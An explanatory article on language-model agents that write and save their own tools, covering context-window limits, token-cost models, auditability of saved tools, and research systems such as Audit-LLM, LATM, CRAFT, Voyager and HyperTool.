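# Language-model agents that build their own tools: how the tools save context and how they can be audited

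## Agents, context windows and self-built tools

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it has finished the task. Most agents act by calling tools, which are named functions that take arguments and return results to the model as text. A person usually writes these functions, but some agents also write their own, save them and call them again in later tasks. These self-built tools let an agent work through far more data than the model could take as input, because the tool processes the data and the model reads only a short answer. However, the data may be very sensitive, and possibly nobody has read the model-written code that processes it.

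Suppose a company suspects an employee of copying customer records before leaving for a competitor. Its security team has three months of the employee's activity logs, covering logins, opened files, emails, web uploads and USB drives, and asks a model whether they show data theft. Audit-LLM, a research system for detecting insider threats, is designed for this kind of problem. If the monitoring software writes 20,000 events a day at about 200 characters each (invented but plausible figures), the logs for sixty working days total about 240 million characters.

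### How much a model can take in

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters for Gemini models, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. At that rate, the logs contain about 60 million tokens. The true count is probably higher, because timestamps, file paths and machine identifiers tend to break into more tokens than ordinary prose.

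The context is the text that goes into the model for one step, and the context window is the largest amount that fits. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats the window as a hard limit on the input a model can process in one step. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* also counts the text the model generates, and compares the window to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. This difference in counting explains why a published window can be larger than the input a model will accept.

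In late 2026 the leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* listed 1 million in November for the company's four latest models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, shared by input and output, for the three versions of Gemini 4 that Google released between 10 and 18 November. The notes also list 1 million for Meta's Muse models, in preview since 9 November, and up to 1 million for a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that followed a week later. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which input can take up at most 922,000, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It launched on Amazon's cloud on 8 September, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*.

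A product can have a smaller context window than the model it runs on. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 has a window of 1 million tokens, but the window is 500,000 tokens in the chat application, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. That page also equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. At that rate, a million tokens is about 2,500 pages, while the employee's logs would fill 150,000 pages.

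A model's effective context, the amount of input it can use without a marked loss of quality, is often smaller than its context window. Tirmazi and colleagues call the decline in quality as input grows "context rot", a common name for it. Anthropic describes it as a decline in the model's ability to recall information accurately from the context, more gradual in some models than in others, and concludes that developers should treat context as a finite resource. It is less clear how much the newest models still suffer from this problem. The software developer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI may largely have overcome it with GPT-6 Astra. Even if he is right, a model with a window of one million tokens cannot take in an input of 60 million tokens at once.

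The company could cut the logs into more than sixty pieces and have a model read each one. A single pass would cost about $480 at Anthropic's listed price for Fable 5.2 of $8 per million input tokens, and a company worried about its customer list might well pay that. A bigger problem is that a theft may show up only when events from different pieces are compared. If an employee copies a file on Monday, renames it two weeks later and uploads it the following month, each event looks innocent on its own. A program can search all three months of logs and match the events.

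### What happens in a tool call

Suppose the security team has given the agent a tool named `search_logs`. Before the model's first step, its context contains the tool's definition, which consists of the name, a one-sentence description (the tool returns log events matching a keyword), and a list of arguments (employee, start date, end date, keyword). To use the tool, the model only outputs a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The software around the model, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the context for the model's next step.

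Tirmazi and colleagues describe an agent as two nested loops, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as their main example. The outer loop waits for a message from the user. The inner loop calls the model, runs any tools the model requests, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. It stops when the model replies without requesting a tool. One user message can lead to dozens of rounds of the inner loop. Most popular agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, have the same design.

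The code of `search_logs` does not have to appear in the exchange. The model chooses a tool based on its definition. If `search_logs` is defined as returning all matching events but its code returns only the first thousand, the model will treat those thousand as the complete set.

A transcript consists of the prompts, visible reasoning, tool calls and returned results that enter and leave the model. It can contain more than the model had in its context at a given step. When the context nears its limit, an agent compacts it, either by selecting parts to keep or by having the model write a summary, and continues from the shorter version. To explain why agents don't go back to the full history each time, Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per question. So agents often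 keep the whole history in storage while the model works from the summary. Someone who reads a stored transcript may therefore see a log entry that the model no longer had when it reached its conclusion.

Tools can come from outside the company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tool definitions, and any agent that supports the protocol can read them and call the tools. Such a server could give agents access to the company's log archive, or to a commercial service whose code the company has never seen.

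A skill here means a stored folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The company might keep one for investigating a departing employee, covering which logs to check first, what counts as normal for a salesperson, and when to bring in the legal department. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any reusable module with four parts: a condition that determines when it applies, a policy that sets the actions, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which an agent can call it. The policy may be written instructions, code, a trained controller or a mixture. The paper defines a tool, by contrast, as a single operation with no decisions inside it. That distinction is hard to maintain once models write the tools, because a saved function can contain any number of decisions and can also meet the paper's definition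 of a skill. For an audit, the important questions are whether a module contains code and where that code came from.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which code can run without reaching the rest of the system. Google Cloud made one kind generally available on 9 September 2026. It is a Linux container in which an agent can run untrusted commands, install packages and change files. Isolation limits the damage bad code can do, but it doesn't make the code correct. A program that analyses the employee's logs also needs those logs inside the sandbox. Beyond that, it should get only the access its task needs, a rule called least privilege.

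### Supplied tools, throwaway code and saved tools

An agent investigating the employee could run three sorts of code, and people who write about agents often treat them as one.

The agent could call `search_logs`, a supplied tool that the security team wrote. Tirmazi and colleagues mean only supplied tools when they say that an agent's developer, its user or a third party can write its tools. Whoever wrote a supplied tool knew what it was for, and there is usually a person or firm to ask when it goes wrong.

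The model could also write twenty lines of Python to count the files that went to USB drives each day, run them in the sandbox, read the sixty numbers that come back and never use the code again. The model has to write out this throwaway code to run it, so the code appears in the transcript next to its result, where a reviewer who doubts the count can read it.

Or it could write a function, `flag_bulk_transfers`, that takes an employee and two dates and returns the days on which an unusual volume of data left the company's machines. The function works well enough, so the agent saves it to its tool library, the collection of tools it can call in later tasks. Two months later, a manager has doubts about another employee. The agent finds the function's definition in the library and calls it for that employee. The transcript of this second investigation contains the function name, three arguments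 and the empty list that the function returned.

Suppose the function skips files smaller than ten megabytes. A customer list can easily be smaller than that. If the agent had written throwaway code, the threshold would be in the transcript, where anyone could question it. In the second investigation, however, the saved tool reports a clean record, and the threshold is in a file that nobody has a reason to open. Keeping the code out of the model's input saves context, but it also hides the flaw by keeping the code out of the transcript.

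Fu and colleagues make a different distinction, between the infrastructure that a system provides, such as predefined tools, sandboxes and permissions, and the code that an agent creates for itself. They put both "temporary tools" and "reusable skills" in the second group, which makes sense for a survey of what agents do with code. For oversight, the difference between temporary tools and reusable skills is more important, because only the code an agent saves goes on running in later tasks without anyone looking at it again.

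People run nearly all software without reading its code. Nobody at the company rereads `search_logs` before using it, and nobody there has ever read the code of the operating system. This is a good reason not to treat self-built tools as uniquely dangerous. But people wrote and tested ordinary software and put their names to it, and companies have long-standing practices for recording who changed what. An agent can write a tool, save it and depend on it within a few minutes, and none of those practices apply unless someone has built them into the system. The natural place for them is admission, the step at which a new tool enters the library and becomes available to later tasks. Admission might depend on a person's approval, a set of tests, or the judgment of the same model that wrote the tool.

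Some systems divide the work between a tool builder, which writes the tools, and an executor, which calls them to do the task. These may be two models or one model in two roles. Either way, the executor may work from the tools' definitions alone. In that case, the model that draws the conclusion about the employee has never had their code in its context.

### What an auditor needs to establish

Suppose the company dismisses the first employee, who takes the case to court. The court appoints an expert who was not there when the agent ran and has no particular reason to trust the company or its software. Auditability is how well such a third party can establish afterwards what happened. Assessing it means answering five questions.

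1. Which code ran? The name `flag_bulk_transfers` doesn't settle it, since the agent may have rewritten the function under the same name between one investigation and the next. The expert needs the exact version that ran on the day.
2. Who or what wrote it? The author might be an employee, a supplier, a model, or a model whose work a person later edited.
3. What data did it read? The arguments give an employee and two dates. They don't show whether the code also opened the employee's medical correspondence, or skipped a week because one file was damaged.
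4. What did it return or send? Whatever the function returns to the model appears in the transcript. Code with network access can also send data somewhere else, and that need not appear there at all.
5. Who authorised it? Someone or something admitted the tool to the library, and someone allowed it to run on this person's logs. The two decisions may lie months apart.

Jiang and colleagues partly address these questions when they compare what there is to govern in tools and in skills. For a tool, they list permission to use it. For a skill, they list its provenance, its sandboxing and its trust tier, which is the level of trust it has for execution. Provenance answers the question about authorship, and the trust tier partly answers the one about authorisation. But all three describe the stored skill, and they can be in order even when there is no record of what the code read on a particular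 day. The court needs logs of the run itself to find that out.

Auditability does not depend on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Interpretability research might one day explain why a model chose ten megabytes as its threshold, but the court's expert doesn't need that explanation. The threshold is in the code, and any competent programmer can find it there if somebody kept the right version. Auditing self-built tools is therefore easier than understanding the models that write them. It mostly requires keeping records, which companies already know how to do but often neglect.

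An audit also differs from live monitoring, in which a person or another program watches the agent at work and can stop it. A monitor might halt a tool that starts uploading logs to an unfamiliar address, whereas an audit comes too late to do so. But a monitor that reads only the transcript sees only a saved tool's name, arguments and result. And if the monitor keeps no record, the court's expert can learn nothing from it a year later.

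## How a tool builder turns a sub-task into a function

*Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that searches company logs for malicious insiders, and describes step by step how a model gets from a broad assignment to a working function. The paper gives three reasons for not simply pasting the logs into a model and asking for a verdict. First, insiders can leak data by email, over the web or on a USB drive, so a detector has to examine their behaviour from several angles. Second, the logs don't fit into the context window, which for GPT-4 was then about 128,000 tokens. Third, a model sometimes contradicts its own findings, for example by correctly identifying a malicious download and then declaring the whole log harmless.

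The system divides the work into three roles, all played by a language model with different prompts. A Decomposer breaks the investigation into sub-tasks, a Tool Builder writes one Python function for each sub-task, and two Executors call the functions and debate their conclusions.

### From log samples to sub-tasks

The Decomposer gets only three sample entries from the log for each type of activity, such as logons, website visits, file operations and emails, and proposes a list of things to check. The system then repeatedly prompts it for any other information needed to detect a threat, until the list covers the investigation. One type of activity can need several sub-tasks. For website visits, the system has to check the address, the content of the page and whether the user downloaded anything harmful.

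Three entries show the format of a log but almost nothing about what is normal at a particular company. Beyond those entries, the Decomposer depends on what the model learned about insider theft in training. If the model omits a method of theft, no sub-task or tool will cover it. Song and colleagues also assume that users act independently, which lets the system examine one user at a time. If two employees share a theft, with one copying the files and the other uploading them, each could look innocent.

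The paper expresses the three roles as mappings. In slightly simplified notation:

```
sub-task(i)  <-  M( log samples, Decomposer prompt )
tool(i)      <-  M( sub-task(i), Tool Builder prompt )
result(i)    <-  M( sub-task(i), Invoke(tool(i)), Executor prompt )
```

M is the language model, i numbers the sub-tasks, and Invoke runs a tool and returns its output. The second line has no term for the full log, because the model writes each tool from a description of the sub-task and a few examples. The third line contains the tool's output instead of its code. The Executor also receives some log entries, which the formula omits. Anything else it learns about the months of activity comes from the tools.

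In practice, the model weighs the intermediate results to reach a final verdict. Song and colleagues write the verdict as the intersection of those results, which taken literally would make a user malicious only if every sub-task turned up something. But in one published example, an Executor concluded that a user was malicious after finding normal use of external drives, four logons (above average) and a visit to a WikiLeaks page.

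### One function through three stages

For the logon check in that example, suppose the sub-task is to find out whether a user logged on unusually often on a given day. The function below is an invented illustration, not code from Audit-LLM.

In the first stage, which Song and colleagues call intent recognition, the Tool Builder gets two kinds of examples. Log examples show what the input looks like, and therefore which arguments the function needs. Result examples show what sort of answer the sub-task calls for. Here the Tool Builder might see a few lines of the logon file, each with a date, a user and the word "Logon" or "Logoff", and a sample result consisting of a day's count and an average. It writes:

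```python
def logon_frequency(user, day):
    per_day = Counter()
    for row in read_log("logon.csv"):
        if row["user"] == user and row["activity"] == "Logon":
            date = datetime.strptime(row["date"][:10], "%d/%m/%Y")
            per_day[date] += 1
    average = sum(per_day.values()) / len(per_day)
    count = per_day[datetime.strptime(day, "%d/%m/%Y")]
    return count, average
```

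The function counts the user's logons on each date in the logon file, averages the counts, and returns the day's count with the average.

The second stage in Audit-LLM is the unit test. A person first enters arguments to see whether the function works. The model then makes three trial calls for the sub-task. If the model extracts the right arguments from the logs and puts them in the right places, the tool enters the toolkit. If a call causes an error, the system records the error and the model uses it to rebuild the tool.

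Suppose the company's logs put the month before the day, but the sample entries all came from the first twelve days of a month, and the model wrongly assumed that the first number was the day. The function reads 01/05/2026 without an error but crashes at 01/13/2026, because there is no thirteenth month. The model receives the error message and swaps the day and month in the date format. Trial calls catch this kind of mistake well because the program stops and prints what went wrong.

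In the third stage, decoration, the Tool Builder adds documentation at the top of the function, so that an Executor with many tools picks the right one. It also rewrites the output in plain language:

```python
    """Compare a user's logons on one day with that user's daily average."""
    ...
    return f"{user} logged on {count} times on {day}; daily average {average:.1f}."
```

The Tool Builder goes through all this once per sub-task, and the finished tools serve every later investigation.

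The example still contains an error. The function divides by the number of days on which the user logged on, when it should divide by the number of days in the log. This makes little difference for someone who works every day. But if an account is unused for a year and then has four logons in one night, only one day counts towards the average, so the function reports four logons against a daily average of 4.0. That result looks normal, even though sudden activity on a dormant account is a classic warning sign.

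The unit test would probably miss this because the call works, the arguments are in the right places, and nobody has a reason to try a dormant account. The documentation is also wrong, since the code doesn't compute a daily average, so an Executor that relies on the documentation will misread the result.

The trial calls in Audit-LLM thus check whether a model can use the tool. The person who enters arguments by hand may notice a strange number, but Song and colleagues don't describe a set of known correct answers to compare it with. They also report no review of the generated code for security flaws and no limit on the data a tool may read. `logon_frequency` needs only one file, but nothing in the procedure they describe would stop a carelessly written version from also opening the email archive.

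### What the tools contributed

Song and colleagues tested Audit-LLM with GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They used three public datasets of simulated activity. The best known, CERT r4.2 from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 18 months and contains about 32.8 million benign log entries and 7,316 malicious ones. To find out what each part of the system contributed, they removed the parts one at a time. On CERT r4.2 they got these results:

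| Version | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.037 |
| Without the debate | 0.946 | 0.935 | 0.069 |
| Without tools | 0.871 | 0.883 | 0.137 |
| Without the Decomposer | 0.834 | 0.856 | 0.172 |
| Without stepwise reasoning | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.292 |
| Basic prompt only | 0.662 | 0.673 | 0.342 |

Removing the tools lowered accuracy by nine points, less than removing the Decomposer (about 13 points) or the stepwise reasoning (about 25). The effect is clearer in the false alarms, which rose from 3.7% to 13.7% of benign cases. Four logons in a day look suspicious until one knows that the user always logs on four times a day, and establishing that requires reading months of logs.

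Song and colleagues write in the text of their paper that removing the tools raised the false-positive rate by 28.7, 28.9 and 22.6 percentage points on the three datasets, but their ablation table shows rises of 10.0, 8.9 and 24.6 points. The figures in the text exactly match the gaps between Audit-LLM and LogPrompt, a competing method, in a different table. This looks like a copying mistake, so the ablation table is the better source for what the tools contributed.

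The decimals also deserve some caution. Accuracy is usually defined as a weighted average of the detection rate and the share of benign cases that the system correctly clears, so it has to lie between them. For the version without the debate, the reported accuracy of 0.946 is higher than both (0.935 and 0.931). Perhaps Song and colleagues averaged their measures in some other way, but they don't explain how.

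A more practical problem is that malicious activity was far more common in the test than it is in real life. Song and colleagues cut the benign samples to below 20,000 because deep-learning methods, which they used for comparison, learn little about malicious behaviour when it is extremely rare. The full system's scores are consistent with a test set of about 1.6 benign samples for each malicious one, compared with nearly 4,500 in the raw data. If the false-positive rate of 3.7% held for every entry in CERT r4.2, the system would raise about 1.2 million false alarms while finding about 7,000 malicious entries. A company would group entries by user and day, which would greatly reduce the false alarms, but its security team would still spend most of its time on innocent people.

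Song and colleagues also ran Audit-LLM for five days on 21 Linux machines used by a development team, and staged four types of attack, including brute-force logins and network sniffing. The system detected all four types. They don't say how many false alarms it raised.

Newer models would presumably do better in every row of the table. The gap between the rows might also change, since a model with a context window of a million tokens can read many more raw entries without any tools.

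### Two Executors with the same tools

The debate is supposed to stop an Executor from contradicting its own evidence. Each Executor works through the sub-tasks alone and produces results and a verdict. If the verdicts differ, the Executors read each other's reasoning and revise their own, up to a fixed number of rounds. If one Executor has found a malicious download but still concludes "benign", the other can point to the download. On CERT r4.2, the debate added only 1.5 points of accuracy but cut the false-positive rate from 6.9% to 3.7%.

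However, both Executors call the same tools. For the dormant account, both call `logon_frequency`, see that four logons match an average of 4.0, and conclude that the logons were normal. The debate continues only while the verdicts differ, so there might be no debate at all. Even if the Executors did argue, they would argue about what the number means, and neither has another source for it. An Executor might notice the error if the log entries in its own input contradicted the tool's output, but the tool exists because the relevant entries don't fit in that input.

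This failure would look reassuring to a reader of the transcript, because two reviewers would seem to reach the same verdict independently and cite the same figure. A second Tool Builder could write its own version of each function, and the system could compare the outputs to expose some errors. However, two models that start from the same examples may well make the same mistake.

### Log analysis since Audit-LLM

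Later papers on insider threats cite Audit-LLM, but its Tool Builder has no obvious successor in the field. Researchers seem to have been more interested in its division of labour between agents. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, credits a three-agent log analyser of this design with greater depth and reliability because it splits the problem into parts. Among other approaches, *DMFI* (2025) fine-tunes language models for the task, and *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) has a model work from structured signs of risk. RedChronos (2025) analyses logs at production scale for corporate security centres.

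In the benchmark *OrgForge-IT* (2026), agents read 51 days of raw activity data in seven-day windows. This avoids the risk of a faulty tool, since the model sees the entries themselves. But if the steps of a theft are weeks apart, no window contains more than one of them. The agent would have to carry the right notes from one window to the next before it knew that they mattered.

### Tools written in advance

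The idea of a model that writes its own tools is older than Audit-LLM. Designs differ mostly in when the model writes a tool and what information it works from, but also in how the tool is checked for correctness.

The method most similar to Audit-LLM is LATM ("LLMs As Tool Makers"), which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. Song and colleagues don't cite it, but its stages closely resemble Audit-LLM's. In LATM, a strong model writes a Python function from three worked examples, tests it on three more, and packages it with sample calls for a cheaper model to use. For puzzles about the order of five objects, GPT-4 wrote a program that checks every possible ordering against the clues. GPT-3.5 then only had to translate each new puzzle into a function call, which raised its accuracy from 66.4% to 79.7%. On scheduling meetings, its accuracy rose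 from 18.9% to 100%. GPT-4 cost over fifteen times as much per call, so using it once to make each tool and leaving the rest to GPT-3.5 saved money. On the ordering puzzles, GPT-4's own accuracy fell from 88.8% to 86.6% with the tool.

When one of LATM's tests fails, the model may rewrite the function call in the test, but it doesn't change the function. Cai and colleagues found that the tests mainly served to produce examples of correct calls, and that error messages helped the model correct a mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. When they used GPT-3.5 as the tool builder, it failed all five attempts on three of the six tasks. On the hard tasks, it failed mainly because its functions worked only for the examples it had seen.

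A tool builder can avoid this by starting from many more examples. *CRAFT* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a dataset of problems with known answers and picks problems that are as different from each other as possible. GPT-4 solves each one in code, the system discards the wrong solutions, and the model turns the rest into general functions. The system then checks the functions, removes duplicates, and collects the remaining ones into a toolset for one field, such as questions about tables or images. When a new problem arrives, a model guesses the name and description of a tool that would help. The system finds tools by comparing these guesses with the names and descriptions in the toolset, and the new problem with the problems the tools came from. Building the toolsets cost about $2,500 in total.

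Since the answers are known, CRAFT can reject a function that runs without errors but returns the wrong result, which Audit-LLM's trial calls can't do. A company could get the same protection for its log tools, but someone would first have to put together a set of accounts with known histories, ideally including a dormant one.

CRAFT's more thorough approach outperformed LATM in a recent comparison. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran the older designs with the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on ten kinds of reasoning problem. The model solved 55.7% of the problems with no tools, 58.3% with LATM and 76.5% with CRAFT. Their own system, SMITH, reached 79.9%. The comparison comes from the makers of a rival system, and its results are sensitive to details. When they fixed grading bugs in another of the older designs,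 its score rose from 40.6% to 55.9%.

Unlike the other designs, SMITH trains one model both to write tools and to call them. The model writes a tool from four easy examples, and the system tests it on sixteen harder questions, so a function that only fits its examples earns little reward. When the model later calls a tool, it sees only the definition, so a vague definition lowers its reward. A tool enters the shared pool if it leads to a correct answer on even one of the sixteen questions. This rule may be fine for training a model, but it would be far too lenient for a tool that helps decide whether someone loses their job.

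A tool builder can also start from code that people have already written. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, argue that models which write everything from scratch end up with simple, narrow tools. Their system, ToolMaker, takes a one-sentence task, an example call and a link to the code behind a scientific paper. An agent installs the code in an isolated container, and the model writes a function that uses it. ToolMaker then runs the example, and if something looks wrong, it diagnoses the problem, rewrites the function and tries again. With GPT-4o it built 15 tools, mostly for medical research, at an average cost of $0.94 each. Twelve passed all of their hidden tests, compared with three of the tools built by OpenHands, a general software agent.

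ToolMaker doesn't have the correct answer to its example call, so the model only checks whether the output looks plausible and free of errors. In two of the three failures, the loop had ended after a single correction, so the model had accepted a faulty tool. One of these tools, which predicts protein structure, failed on a sequence with a masked position, which the example call didn't have. When Wölflein and colleagues added one to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed. The dates in the logon example also went wrong because the samples happened to leave out the difficult case.

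An auditor of tools like these reviews code from two sources. Researchers wrote most of it and may have tested it thoroughly, while a model wrote the part that connects it to the agent.

### Tools written during the task

Other systems write a tool only when a problem requires one. In *CREATOR*, by Qian, Han and colleagues (2023), a model given a maths problem first writes a general function, then separately writes the code that applies it to the problem's numbers. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and repairs the code. On competition problems, ChatGPT solved 59.7% this way, compared with 57.2% when it wrote both parts in one step and 53.9% when it wrote an ordinary program with the same chance to repair errors. A program that runs but gives a wrong answer stays uncorrected, as it would in Audit-LLM.

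Qian and colleagues also tested whether such functions are worth keeping. They made 100 sets of three questions that had different stories but could be solved by the same method, then reused a correct tool from one question on the other two. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.3%, with 39 sets improving and two getting worse. But the experimenters had the answers and could select correct tools, while an agent that saves its own tools usually has to guess which ones are correct.

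Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, has a better way to check whether a function works. GPT-4 sets itself tasks, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a function for each. It revises the function for up to four rounds, using error messages and feedback from the game. A second instance of GPT-4 then judges from the state of the game whether the task is done, and if so, Voyager saves the function in a library for later use. Without this check, Voyager discovered 73% fewer items. The check can also fail, as when the second GPT-4 didn't recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Still, the game provides an independent test, since a shovel the agent has made will be in its inventory, whereas a log contains no such confirmation that an employee was innocent.

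Voyager's library helped it in new worlds. To make a diamond pickaxe in one, the agent needed about 19 rounds of prompting with the library and 36 without it.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent agent that fixes software bugs and does not keep its tools between problems. It starts with only a command line, and after every step it receives a short reminder to consider whether a new tool would help. Voyager is prompted to write generic, reusable functions, whereas Live-SWE-agent is told that a tool can serve any purpose and need not be general. The agent wrote about three scripts per problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 76% of a sample of 50 problems, compared with 62% without tool creation and 64% with instructions about tools but no repeated reminder. These are differences of only six or seven problems. On the full set of 500, the gain was smaller,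 from 70.6% to 75.4%.

Weak models can do worse with this freedom. GPT-5-Nano dropped from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Cai and colleagues had seen similar results with GPT-3.5 two years earlier. Writing good tools therefore seems to take a stronger model than using them.

One of Live-SWE-agent's scripts searches a codebase for a piece of text. It skips folders that rarely matter and returns only the first 20 matches, to save context. This is sensible for the problem at hand, and the agent that wrote the script has just seen the limit in its own code. Xia and colleagues suggest that future agents could save useful tools as skills instead of discarding them. An agent that loaded this script a month later could mistake the first 20 matches for all of them, just as it could with a `search_logs` function that stops at a thousand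 events.

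## How self-built tools save context

Tools save context in three ways. The largest saving comes from processing data outside the model. A search script, for example, saves a little context by stopping after 20 matches, but far more because the model never reads the files that don't match. An agent can also leave a tool's definition out of its context until a task calls for it, and once it has saved a procedure, it doesn't have to work the procedure out again. Only this last saving depends on keeping the tool, since throwaway code also processes data outside the model, and an agent can load the definitions of supplied tools on demand just as easily.

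### A cost model

Suppose a task needs information from n records of t tokens each. If the model reads them all, they cost n·t tokens. If it calls a tool instead, its context takes in the tool's definition (d tokens), the call (a) and the result (r). Building the tool also costs B tokens, including failed attempts and tests. Over K uses, the totals are:

```
reading the records:  K · n·t
using a tool:         B + K · (d + a + r)
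```

The two are equal when

```
K = B / (n·t − d − a − r)
```

The tool saves context overall after more than K uses. If n·t is smaller than d + a + r, it never saves more context than it uses.

K is tiny for large logs. *Insight-LLM* (2025), a study of insider-threat detection, reports that CERT r4.2, one of Audit-LLM's test sets, has 32.8 million entries covering 1,000 employees. That is about 32,800 entries per employee. If each entry takes 50 tokens, one employee's log is about 1.6 million tokens. Fifty is probably too low, since *A Graph Based Framework for Malicious Insider Threat Detection* (2018) notes that the dataset stores the page's content with every website visit. GPT-4's 128,000-token window in 2024 would have held about 8% of this log, and a million-token window would hold about 60%.

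Suppose a tool that counts logons has a definition of 100 tokens, a call of 40 and a result of 30. The agent then takes in 170 tokens per employee instead of 1.6 million. If building the tool took 20,000 tokens, K is about 0.012, so using it on the first employee saves about eighty times as many tokens as building it took. This comparison overstates the saving a little, because an agent interested only in logons could skip the emails and website visits. The saving is much smaller when the input is small. Reading twenty records takes only 1,000 tokens, so the same tool saves 830 tokens per use and needs 25 uses to make up for the tokens spent building it.

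The formula counts all tokens equally, but their prices differ. Tirmazi and colleagues give Claude Fable 5's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Writing a tool produces a lot of output, so the formula understates the cost of B.

However, the formula counts each record only once. *ProgAgent* (2026) explains that results stay in the context under direct tool calling. If a log extract arrives ten steps before the end of a task, the model therefore processes it ten times. Providers charge less for repeated input, which reduces the effect.

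Throwaway code is a tougher competitor than reading. Let w be the tokens the model needs to work out a program from scratch, including its reasoning and any debugging. A saved tool replaces w with a definition and a call, and the result drops out because both versions return it:

```
K = B / (w − d − a)
```

If the model can write the logon-counting script in 400 tokens, reusing a saved tool saves only 260 tokens each time, and it takes 77 uses to reach a net saving. If a reliable program takes 10,000 tokens of trial and error to write, the tool reaches a net saving on the third use. Saving a tool therefore makes sense for procedures that are hard to get right or that come up constantly. Otherwise, the agent might as well rewrite a short script when it needs one.

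### When the library grows

So far, the model has loaded one definition. If the agent has L tools and loads all their definitions, d becomes L·d. Ten definitions of 100 tokens each use as many tokens as reading the twenty records, before the agent has called any tool. Two thousand would take up 200,000 tokens, more than GPT-4's context window in 2024.

To avoid loading the whole tool library into context, agents usually use retrieval, searching the library and loading only the few definitions that look relevant, as in CRAFT. The amount of context used then depends on how many definitions the search returns instead of on the size of the library.

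In November 2025, Anthropic published a much-quoted example of this. An agent has to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer record in Salesforce. The tools are stored as files in a folder, and the agent reads only the two definitions it needs. This cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000 compared with loading every definition at the start. According to the post, code can also process data outside the model. The transcript of a two-hour meeting might add 50,000 tokens if it passed through the model, but code can move it directly to Salesforce. In another example, code filters a spreadsheet so that the agent sees five rows instead of 10,000.

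These figures are illustrative and don't come from a controlled trial. The drop to 2,000 tokens depends on how many unused tools the agent had to begin with. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, found the proposal convincing but pointed out that Anthropic had supplied no code to implement it.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) describes controlled tests in which three open-weight models were given 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. In one version, the model had every tool definition and called the tools directly. In another, a second, small model first chose which definitions to load. The other two versions let the agent write a script that called the tools and returned only its final output. The table gives average tokens per task, with success rates in brackets.

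| Model | All definitions, direct calls | Selected definitions, direct calls | Script, agent searches for definitions | Script, selected definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26,602 (86%) | 15,099 (82%) | 4,362 (99%) | 5,703 (98%) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16,779 (87%) | 10,439 (87%) | 5,112 (89%) | 3,921 (93%) |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 74,608 (36%) | 35,547 (56%) | 7,553 (55%) | 9,867 (67%) |

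Even with only 42 tools, loading fewer definitions cut token use by 38% to 52%. Letting the agent write scripts as well cut the remaining token use by 62% to 72%. All 119 tasks came from 21 templates, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work.

Rai also found that a longer definition can save tokens. The scripts in the table relied on definitions that described what each tool returns, such as a list or a set of named fields. When Rai removed these descriptions, Gemma's success rate fell from 89% to 66% and Nemotron's from 55% to 16%, and both used thousands more tokens per task. A tool builder that trims its documentation to keep d small may end up with tools that take more tokens to use.

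Retrieval can also miss the right tool. Rai's selecting model left out a needed tool in 3 of the 119 tasks. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models both with only the tool definitions they needed and with 128 definitions. With direct calls, the extra definitions lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, or less than one of the 31 questions per model. When the models had to look up definitions in files, accuracy fell by 32 points. For a library of about a hundred tools, a poor search may therefore lower accuracy more than giving the model every definition.

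### Savings in practice

*HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests the effect of processing data outside the model. It gives a small model, Qwen3-8B, a single tool that accepts a block of code. The code can call other tools, filter their results and pass values between them, and only the block's final result enters the model's context. Du and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the same tasks, one to work this way and the other to make one tool call at a time.

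On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with real MCP servers, the HyperTool version solved 33.3% of tasks with an average of 816,000 tokens, while the step-by-step version solved 20.9% with 955,000. Most of the gain came from financial analysis, where accuracy rose from 32.5% to 62.5% and token use fell from 916,000 to 199,000. These tasks involve a lot of fetching, filtering and arithmetic, which code does well.

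In web search, however, HyperTool used 1,379,000 tokens, compared with 861,000 for the baseline, and gained two percentage points. Du and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to deeper exploration. That may be true, but the deeper search found hardly any more answers, so it is not clearly an improvement. When each page determines where to look next, the model has to read the pages, and code can keep little of their text out of the context.

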